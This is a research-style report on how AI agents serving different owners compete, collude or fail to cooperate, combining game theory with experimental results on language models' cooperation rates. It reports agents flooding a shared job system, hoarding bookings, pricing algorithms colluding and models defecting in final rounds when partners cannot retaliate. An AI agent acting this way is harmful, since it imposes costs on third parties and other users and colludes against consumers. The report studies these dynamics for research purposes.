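# Strategic and Selfish Behaviour Between AI Agents with Different Owners

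## AI agents that act for different owners

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with tools and a task. It can search the web, write and run programs, send messages or pay for things without asking for approval at each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its owner, which economists call its "principal". Agents with different owners use the same websites, markets and software, and what one agent does for its owner can leave someone else worse off.

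*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which many personal assistants, each working for a different user, depend on one online service that can handle only so many requests at a time. Each assistant can limit its requests, or send them as fast as it can to get its own user answers sooner. If too many send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for every user. The assistants do not know who the others are and have no way to agree on fair use.

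Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, such as the waiting time a user saves. Welfare is the total or average payoff of all the parties being counted. Suppose that several users' assistants share a service, and each can send it ten or a hundred requests a minute. Sending a hundred gets an assistant's user a quicker answer whatever the other assistants do, so they all send a hundred, the service clogs, and every user waits longer than if all had kept to ten. If one assistant went back to ten alone, its user would wait even longer. Sending a hundred is therefore a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, though the outcome need not be good for any of them.

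The users are in a social dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. A party cooperates if its action benefits the group, and defects if its action benefits itself but harms the group. Both terms apply regardless of motive, so an assistant that sends a hundred requests a minute defects even if it has no information that other users exist. The extra delay for those users is an externality, a harm or benefit to someone who had no say in the action. Externalities also affect people who have no agent, such as the operators of some small code-hosting sites that crawlers knocked offline while gathering text for language models.

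A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) turned out much like the case of the shared service. Agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that contacted the system thirty times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this largely to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to choose the same plan. It is therefore unclear from this run how much of the congestion came from the incentive to compete for bandwidth and how much came from the agents choosing the same plan at once. Agents from several developers should be less similar, but they would still have that incentive.

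Willis and colleagues point out that, in practice, agents make decisions too quickly and too often for an owner to restrain them by checking every request, so a person can realistically supervise only the policy, meaning the general instruction under which the agent then runs by itself. Payment tools already work this way. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes the "Wallet" that OpenAI unveiled in November 2026, which lets an agent complete a purchase within limits that the customer sets. Such a limit protects the customer's money but not other people affected by the agent's actions, and the customer has no particular reason to add a limit that would protect them.

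General instructions also leave gaps. "Get me the figures by noon" does not specify how heavily an assistant may use a shared service, so that depends on the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to act towards others when its instructions leave the choice open.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, by whether anyone would want the agents to cooperate and, if so, whether the agents have the same goal. Most later work uses the same names for these failures, or similar ones.

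Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite shared goals. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a rule from India that they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. This shows that two competent agents with the same goal can still block an ambulance. The high failure rate is unsurprising, since the models were trained on opposite rules, and it does not indicate how often such a clash would happen on a real road.

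When agents have different goals, their failure to cooperate is called conflict. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its owner can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if every diner's assistant does it, the restaurants look full and nobody can book. Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly than people do in everyday speech, as any outcome among parties with partly differing goals where some other outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This definition includes wars, but also the overfishing of a lake, even if no two boats ever came near each other.

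Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents that were meant to compete or act independently cooperate at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German retail petrol market, where pricing algorithms far simpler than a language model colluded. Sellers gain from such collusion because drivers pay more for petrol.

Progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another's behaviour. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which more capable agents may make worse. For example, an assistant that is better at finding free tables can hold more of them.

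### Teams of agents with one owner

Much of what companies call a "multi-agent system" is a group of agents with one owner, splitting one job. Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to have identical goals in this setting, and so it is also where they most expect miscoordination, which is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Agents with one owner already do useful work together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a computer each and a shared forum, and told them all to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, but they used about a quarter of the computation and worked within narrower bounds. On the parts of the code that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

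Even agents with a common goal do worse when their work depends on one another's. Anthropic also had teams of agents build a computer game over twelve hours. With older models, few of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program, often because they conflicted with other agents' changes. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, mostly avoided these conflicts by having each agent edit only its own files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the quality of the games, which were poor throughout.

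A single owner can rewrite every agent's instructions or stop them all, but nobody has that power over agents that belong to a hundred different people. In August 2026, Anthropic's assessment was that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a clear result, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals.

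### Where the question came from

Researchers simulated groups of interacting programs as early as the 1970s. Much of the later work assumed that the programs shared a goal, and in 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued for studying parties whose interests partly clash. In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed making cooperation its own research field within AI. Dafoe, Hughes and their colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that AI research had concentrated too much on the intelligence of single agents. They used "cooperative AI" to mean research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

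Several of the paper's examples involve self-driving cars. In one, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road and would let the cars behind pass if none of them would then take the space. The other drivers cannot make that promise credible, so everyone waits. The paper also notes that machines will often act for particular people while affecting others, which is the premise of this report. It warns that skill at cooperating can also be used to exclude or coerce those outside the group.

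Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to language models in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. One of the 18 unsolved problems they list is that making each agent safe by itself does not make a group of them safe. They argue from game theory that a choice that is best for an agent considered alone can leave every agent worse off when the others also choose strategically.

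They cautioned that a proof about perfectly self-interested players may be a poor guide to language models, so experiments are needed to find out how the models behave. The players in game theory have an explicit objective and pursue it consistently. Language models have no explicit objective, they show many of the biases of the people whose text they learned from, and interaction with other agents was probably only a small part of their training.

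Hammond and colleagues wrote in a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that making every agent faithful to its own owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. *New Report*, the foundation's accompanying announcement, acknowledged that most of the dynamics they warned of had not yet emerged.

### How much agents with different owners interact in late 2026

Shopping provides the best figures. Autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The same article cites data from the software company Adobe showing that AI-generated traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from the year before. But traffic is a loose measure of agent activity, because it can include shoppers who ask an assistant for ideas, click a link and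 then buy the item themselves.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting only orders that an agent itself placed with merchants in Forter's network. From 26 to 30 November 2026, these orders were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't give the number of orders, and if agents still place under 1% of all orders, such growth mostly means that they placed almost none a year earlier. Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September 2026, accounted for 53% of agents' orders in the week to 29 November, followed by xAI's Grok at 19% and ChatGPT at 18%.

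Customers are wary of letting AI agents buy for them, and they have some reason to be. Wahba reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. When Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

Few of these purchases involve an agent on each side. Forter found that in the week of 23 November, 80% of agents' orders went through the store's ordinary pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. The other 20% used a protocol through which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Either way, the buyer's agent usually meets a fixed price and a payment form. Large retailers have their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky and Home Depot's Magic Apron, but these mainly serve human customers. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) wrote that Muse and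 its rival Instinct could make direct dealing between buyers' and sellers' agents possible, and in October 2026 he still described it as a prospect.

Companies have gone further than households in letting agents negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. These agents act for the buyer, and the supplier may well still be represented by a person. In finance, Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of AI agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars, but that such groups were still relatively rare.

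There is less evidence about shared software. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that agents were taking on more tasks in shared codebases. It based one experiment, in which agents received contradictory instructions for the same program, on behaviour it had seen in real use. It also described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy" and expected agents to interact more in the real world soon.

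All these figures leave out indirect contact. Two shopping agents can compete for the last discounted television without ever exchanging a message, and the slower one finds it sold out. The assistants in Willis and colleagues' example affect one another in the same way, through a shared service, and a count of negotiations between agents would not include any of these interactions.

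## Why agents that serve their owners well can leave all of them worse off

The public goods game puts numbers on dilemmas like that of the shared online service. Each of n players has one unit of money and either pays it into a common fund or keeps it. The fund multiplies everything it receives by a factor k and shares the result equally among all n players, including those who kept their money. In the version that Willis and colleagues use to test language models, a player's payoff is

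number of contributors × k / n, plus 1 if the player kept its money.

With four players and k = 2, this gives the following payoffs.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

If all four players contribute, each gets 2. A player who keeps its money while the other three contribute gets 2.5. But every player has the same incentive to keep its money, and if all four do, each gets only 1.

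Each unit a player contributes is doubled and split equally among the four players. The contributor therefore gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5, whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.5 between them. The same conflict between individual and group interest exists for any multiplier k between 1 and the number of players n, because each contributed unit then produces more than one unit for the group but returns less than one to the contributor.

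The temptation not to contribute is stronger in larger groups. With 64 players and the same k, a contribution still produces two units, but the giver's share is only 2/64, or about 0.03. The giver therefore loses about 0.97 overall, instead of 0.5. Each player still gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does.

Suppose each of the 64 players is an agent whose owner told it to earn as much as it can. Every agent follows this instruction correctly by keeping the money, and every owner ends up with 1 instead of 2. An owner who switched to a more generous agent would be 0.97 worse off, so owners have a reason to choose selfish ones.

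How much group size affects free-riding depends on the good being shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that, in more realistic cases, the incentive to free-ride does not depend on the number of players but grows with the number who already contribute, because each further contribution adds less. The claim about the number of players fits goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. A repair to free software is worth as much to each user whether 4 people use it or 64. Users of an online service, by contrast, divide its capacity among them, as the players in the game divide the fund.

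Willis and colleagues also use a game with a different structure, in which a disaster strikes unless at least half of the players contribute. With four players, if exactly one other player contributes, a second contributor gives up 1 and gains 2, so two players can keep contributing out of self-interest alone. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for all four to free-ride, because a single contribution doesn't prevent the disaster. Selfishness does more damage in a third game, about a shared stock such as a forest. If all the players harvest with restraint, the stock regrows and each gets 2 in every one of 20 rounds. If all harvest intensively in the first round, each gets 4 and then nothing for the other 19, because the stock never recovers.

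### Delegation games

In the public goods game, each agent has exactly the same goals as its owner. Real agents may have different goals, and they also make mistakes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows how much each kind of failure can harm the owners.

A delegation game consists of two games with the same moves, which only the agents make. The agents' game gives the value of each outcome to the agents, and the owners' game gives its value to the owners. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the coast road, minus 3 if both cars choose the motorway or 2 if both choose the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whichever road the other takes, so both take it and get 3 points each. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would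 have averaged 4 points by taking different roads. If one of the passengers wanted the sea view, there is also a failure of control, because the car did not do what its owner wanted.

Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation into four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its owner's | The two have identical preferences |
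| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did | The agent makes the best possible reply |
| Collective alignment (CA) | Each agent's preferences with the aim of raising total welfare | All the agents have identical preferences |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' welfare with that of their worst Nash equilibrium and of their best outcome | Competent agents reach the best outcome |

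The four measures are provably independent: fixing any three still lets the fourth take any value. Faithful and competent agents can therefore still fail to cooperate.

Theorem 1 of the paper puts an upper limit on the owners' loss, L, which is the highest average payoff the owners could have had minus the one they get. In slightly simplified notation, it states that

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(W − E) + (1 − CC)(B − W)] + F.

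- (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the cost of agents that want something other than what their owners want. The sum runs over the n owners, mᵢ is the strength of owner i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.
- W − E is the cost of the agents' mistakes. W is their average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, and E is the lowest it can fall to when they make errors of the size that their competence allows.
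- (1 − CC)(B − W) is the cost of failing to cooperate, where B is the highest average payoff the agents could reach.
- r converts the agents' payoffs into the owners', and F corrects for agents that count their owners' gains on different scales. F is zero if they all use the same scale.

This loss to the owners is at most the sum of the losses from misaligned, incompetent and uncooperative agents, plus a correction if the agents' payoffs give some owners more weight than others. Collective alignment (CA) limits a separate loss, the gap between the owners' ideal outcomes and the best average they can reach. In the car example, each car would do best with the motorway to itself, which is worth 6, but the best average is 4. The paper also shows that this gap is at most a fixed multiple of 1 − CA.

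If every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly competent, and all use the same scale, the terms for misalignment and mistakes are zero and the theorem reduces to L ≤ r(1 − CC)(B − W). If the agents do not cooperate at all, CC is 0, and the owners can lose the whole difference between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium.

A small game shows how large that difference can be. Two agents with different owners can each look something up for the other. Each lookup costs the agent's own owner one cent and is worth a dollar to the other owner. If x is the cent an agent saves by refusing, an owner's payoff in dollars is as follows.

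| | Other agent helps | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent helps | 1 | 0 |
| Own agent refuses | 1 + x | x |

Refusing earns x more whatever the other agent does, so two agents that faithfully maximise their owners' payoffs both refuse. This is the only Nash equilibrium for any x above zero. When x is 0.01, each owner gets 0.01 but could have had 1. Payoffs range from 0 to 1.01, so the loss of 0.99 is about 98% of the range. Lemma 2 of the paper proves the general point with slightly different payoffs, for which the loss is exactly 1 − x of the range. As x approaches zero, the loss approaches the whole range, even though neither agent is at fault.

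Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma to prove that giving the agents nearly identical aims does not rule this out either. In the usual version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between 2 and 100 dollars. It pays both travellers the lower figure, but if the figures differ, it adds 2 dollars for the traveller who named the lower one and subtracts 2 from the other's payment. Both travellers want the lower figure to be high, and their payoffs never differ by more than 4 dollars. But if one names 100, the other does best with 99, to which the best reply is 98, and so on down to the only Nash equilibrium, where both name 2. As the range of allowed figures grows, the travellers' aims become almost the same while the loss approaches 100% of the range. This example is weaker evidence than the lookups, because both players must follow a long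 chain of reasoning and expect the other to follow it too.

Both games are extreme cases, built to prove that a loss is possible. Sourbut and colleagues also generated games at random and found that the owners' welfare rose with each of the four measures. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

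### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of how much self-interest harms a group is the price of anarchy, which the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the welfare of the best possible outcome divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that self-interest does not reduce welfare. In the public goods game with k = 2, it is 2 for any number of players. In the lookup game, it is 1/x, or 100.

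The price of anarchy has no upper limit in the lookup game, because x can be arbitrarily small. *Cities at Play* (2026) also finds no limit in a model of urban neighbourhoods, where welfare at equilibrium can be a negligible share of the best possible.

Self-interest does less harm in road traffic. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while a second takes 60 minutes if every car uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. The second road is never slower, so every car takes it and every trip lasts an hour. If half the cars took the first road, the average trip would last 45 minutes. Self-interest therefore makes the average trip a third longer than necessary, which is a price of anarchy of 4/3. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) reports that this is the maximum for any network in which delays rise linearly with traffic. The paper also cites simulations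 in which self-interested learning programs did significantly better on such roads than perfectly rational drivers would in theory. Programs that learn by trial and error may not settle into the equilibrium predicted for rational players.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies an emerging kind of market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so each agent has a reason to bid less than the job is worth to it and keep the difference. Suppose a job is worth 10 to one agent and 8 to another. If the first bids 6 in the hope of a large profit and the second bids 7, the second gets the job and welfare is 8 instead of 10.

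Trivedi and colleagues instead report the share of the best possible welfare that the equilibrium preserves. In the worst case it is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Close competition raises this guarantee, to about 82% if the runner-up always values the job at no less than half the average top value. If several agents each reach 90% of the average top value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63% with two such agents but rises to about 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. In auctions that the researchers simulated from data on real language models, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case.

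This is fairly good news for such auctions, but the welfare measured is only that of the bidders and the auctioneer. The model assumes that users exactly break even, and it leaves out externalities. An auction also makes selfish agents compete for something that one of them will then use well. In the lookup game and the public goods game, nothing makes self-interest benefit the group in this way.

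### When the same parties meet again

Most people would expect two agents that deal with each other every day to exchange lookups, and the theory allows for it. The lookup game is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma for two players. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the players did not defect every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of Flood's report that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game. He also described how cooperation could be an equilibrium if the game had no fixed end, with each player cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever.

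Whether this works depends on the payoffs and on how much the players value future rounds. Let T (temptation) be the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates, R (reward) the payoff when both cooperate, and P (punishment) the payoff when both defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future: a payoff in the next round counts w times as much as the same payoff now. This weight can represent a player's patience or the probability of another round.

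An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP / (1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, and solving for w gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the lookup game, T − R is 0.01 and T − P is 1, so a weight of 0.01 is enough. Two strangers' agents lose almost everything in this game, but it is one of the easiest in which to sustain cooperation if the same two agents keep meeting. In the four-player public goods game, where T is 2.5, R is 2 and P is 1, the weight must be at least a third, assuming the other three stop contributing after a single defection.

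Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments on 2,415 people and estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round of a game whose payoffs require a weight of a third under the formula. For players who had already played 14 repeated games, the estimate was 20% when the chance of another round was about one in ten, 50% when it was one in two, and 81% when it was about nine in ten. A chance of one in two comfortably meets the condition, yet half of the players would still defect. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet even for someone unsure what the other player would do. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports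 that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience.

Many dealings between agents don't meet the condition. In a one-off meeting, w is 0 and defection is always the better choice for each player. A known last round can also prevent cooperation. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom behave this way in experiments, and the theory allows cooperation until near the end if each player thinks the other might be the kind that reciprocates. But an agent that runs for only one task may have no later rounds to consider, even if its owner does.

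Anonymity has the same effect as a one-off meeting. An agent might deal with a million others in a day, but if none of them can recognise it later, none can punish it for defecting. Reputation systems can partly make up for this by giving others a record to act on, and contracts can do so by penalising defection directly.

In large groups, the obstacle to cooperation is the difficulty of punishing defectors. For the public goods game with 64 players, the formula requires a weight of only about 0.49, compared with a third for four players. But the formula assumes that one defection ends cooperation for everyone. If each agent fails to contribute by mistake in 1% of rounds, a group of four gets through 96% of rounds without a mistake and a group of 64 only 53%, so the large group's cooperation would probably collapse within a few rounds. If the group instead stops contributing only when many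 have defected, each agent can free-ride unpunished while defectors are few. In Willis and colleagues' games, the players see how many contributed in the last round but not who, so they cannot punish only the defectors.

Repeated play can also sustain bad agreements. Suppose one agent in the lookup game helps only every second round and threatens to stop for good if the other ever refuses to help. The other agent's owner gets an average of 0.50 per round if the agent accepts this and 0.01 if it resists, so a patient agent accepts. The first owner gets slightly more than 1, and average welfare is about 0.75 instead of 1. Even an agreement that suits both parties may be bad for people outside it. Sellers' agents that meet in the same market every day can use the same threat to keep prices high, and this gets easier the more weight they put on the future.

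## How language models behave when self-interest and the common good conflict

The theory so far describes agents that pursue their owners' payoffs. A language model given only the rules of the public goods game and no goal has no payoff to maximise, so its choice depends on its disposition. Researchers have been measuring these dispositions since 2023 with games like those in the last section. Many models cooperate more than people do in similar games. Others almost never cooperate, and some do either, depending on how the researchers set up the game.

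### Where a disposition comes from

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. This text includes stories about generosity, advice on haggling, and economics textbooks that explain why a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model at this stage could continue a description of the game in many ways. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it earns a high score. Where the scores reflect human judgements of how helpful and considerate an answer is, cooperative answers probably score well. Li and Shirado (2025) suggest in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that this is why ordinary chat models are so generous in economic games.

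Developers train "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado speculate that these models tend to compete because some of the techniques behind them come from poker programs, and in poker one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler possible explanation is that working through the payoffs step by step makes a model more likely to reach the textbook answer, which is to defect.

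Modifying a finished model can change how often it cooperates. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine publicly downloadable models, including versions of Llama 3.1 that outsiders had modified to remove its trained refusals. These versions cooperated at different rates from the originals.

The prompt can also change what a model does, for example by describing the other player as a partner or a rival, mentioning how many rounds remain, or stating a goal.

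### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games for two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Relabelling the options, changing their order or paying in dollars instead of points made no difference. But when the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

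This evidence doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 is selfish, because defecting is also the rational strategy in game theory when players know which round is last. Akata and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they tried the sentence about mistakes.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each play 100-round games against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They prompted the models to get the most points in the long run. Llama 2 mostly defected against partners that cooperated in less than roughly two thirds of rounds, and mostly cooperated with more cooperative ones. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner never defected. Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people.

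However, a random partner doesn't react to the other player's moves, so defecting always earns more against it. The models could not know at the start that their partner was random, but they saw its last ten moves throughout. Llama 3 was arguably just better at the task in the prompt.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models hold back when they share a resource. In one version, five copies of a model fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each copy takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month and split the catch equally, each gets 20 tons.

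Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. Piatti and colleagues trace most of the failures to poor foresight, as the models did not work out how their catches would affect the lake. Greed alone would not explain the failures, since even a purely selfish agent should want more than one month's fishing. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource going for longer. Telling each agent what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes part of this prompt: "the shared resources will decrease next month".

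### Whether models are kinder than people

Several studies suggest that models behave less selfishly than people by default. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that matched experiments on people. When partners changed from round to round, so that nobody could expect a favour in return, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models did so more than 80% of the time.

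But other models cooperate far less than people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long, with options labelled by neutral letters. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of that range, though a single round gives them less reason to cooperate than ten rounds with the same partner.

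Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. Other developers' models changed a great deal from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An owner who upgrades an agent to the next version may therefore get one that treats others quite differently, and the usual capability tests would not show the change.

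A model's average cooperation rate also doesn't show when it defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

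Affonso's averages also depend on the partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% after a defection, so its overall rate would be much lower among defectors. The most capable models played only one game in each condition and faced only simple programs with fixed strategies, while the cheaper models also played one another. Small gaps between models therefore mean little. GPT-5 Nano's low rate is more reliable, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

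#### Cooperation that helps nobody

A model that contributes every time may not be doing it for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, all six lose everything with probability p.

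An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a risk p of losing all 40 units, and so keeps 40(1 − p) on average. That is 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. Contributing leaves the group better off on average only if the risk is above 50%.

Huynh and colleagues ran the game with six copies of each of five models. At every risk above zero, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. In the original experiment, by contrast, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Extreme caution might explain why a model would pay 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, but it cannot explain why four of the five models still contributed when the risk was zero. Only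 GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money in that case.

Concern for the group can't explain contributions at zero risk either, because they help nobody. Three of the models mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately whether contributing or keeping would earn more, yet these models contributed the same amount at low and high risk. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be the obvious answer to a prompt that gives a target and a number of players. Grok 4.20's groups reached the target in every game but contributed so much that each player kept only 5 units on average, when the best possible play would have left each with 25.5.

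The models responded to their partners, but not always sensibly. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units on average when playing with five programs that always contributed the maximum. Qwen3-235B contributed more with partners that gave nothing than with generous ones, even though the group could not reach the target when its partners gave nothing. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5%.

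When the risk was zero, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7 units.

#### When the selfish choice is also wrong

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) adds the possibility of breaking a promise or harming an outsider to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In one scenario, two companies that develop language models can each train on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If only one company violates privacy, it wins 75% of the new users, and if both do, a scandal shrinks the market for both. The other scenarios involve a contract to report earnings truthfully and a cheap but polluting way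 to make a household cleaner. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

Of the nine models, Qwen-3-235B chose the moral option least often (7.9% of the time) and GPT-4o-mini most often (76.3%). All nine cooperated more than they did in a version of the games without the moral story, where cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 34%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20.1% without the story to 68.1% with it, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 0.7% to 15.3%.

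The partner in these games was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. A player that copied its partner's last move would cooperate about half the time overall. Without the moral story, all nine models cooperated less than that, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are kind by default. With the moral story, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cooperated more than a copying player would, so they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

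### Whether more reasoning makes models more selfish

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play one round of the four-player public goods game from the last section. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When prompted to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again also cut contributions by more than half. Since the model was the same throughout, the extra reasoning must have caused the drop.

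They then compared four pairs of models. The figures are contributions out of 100.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

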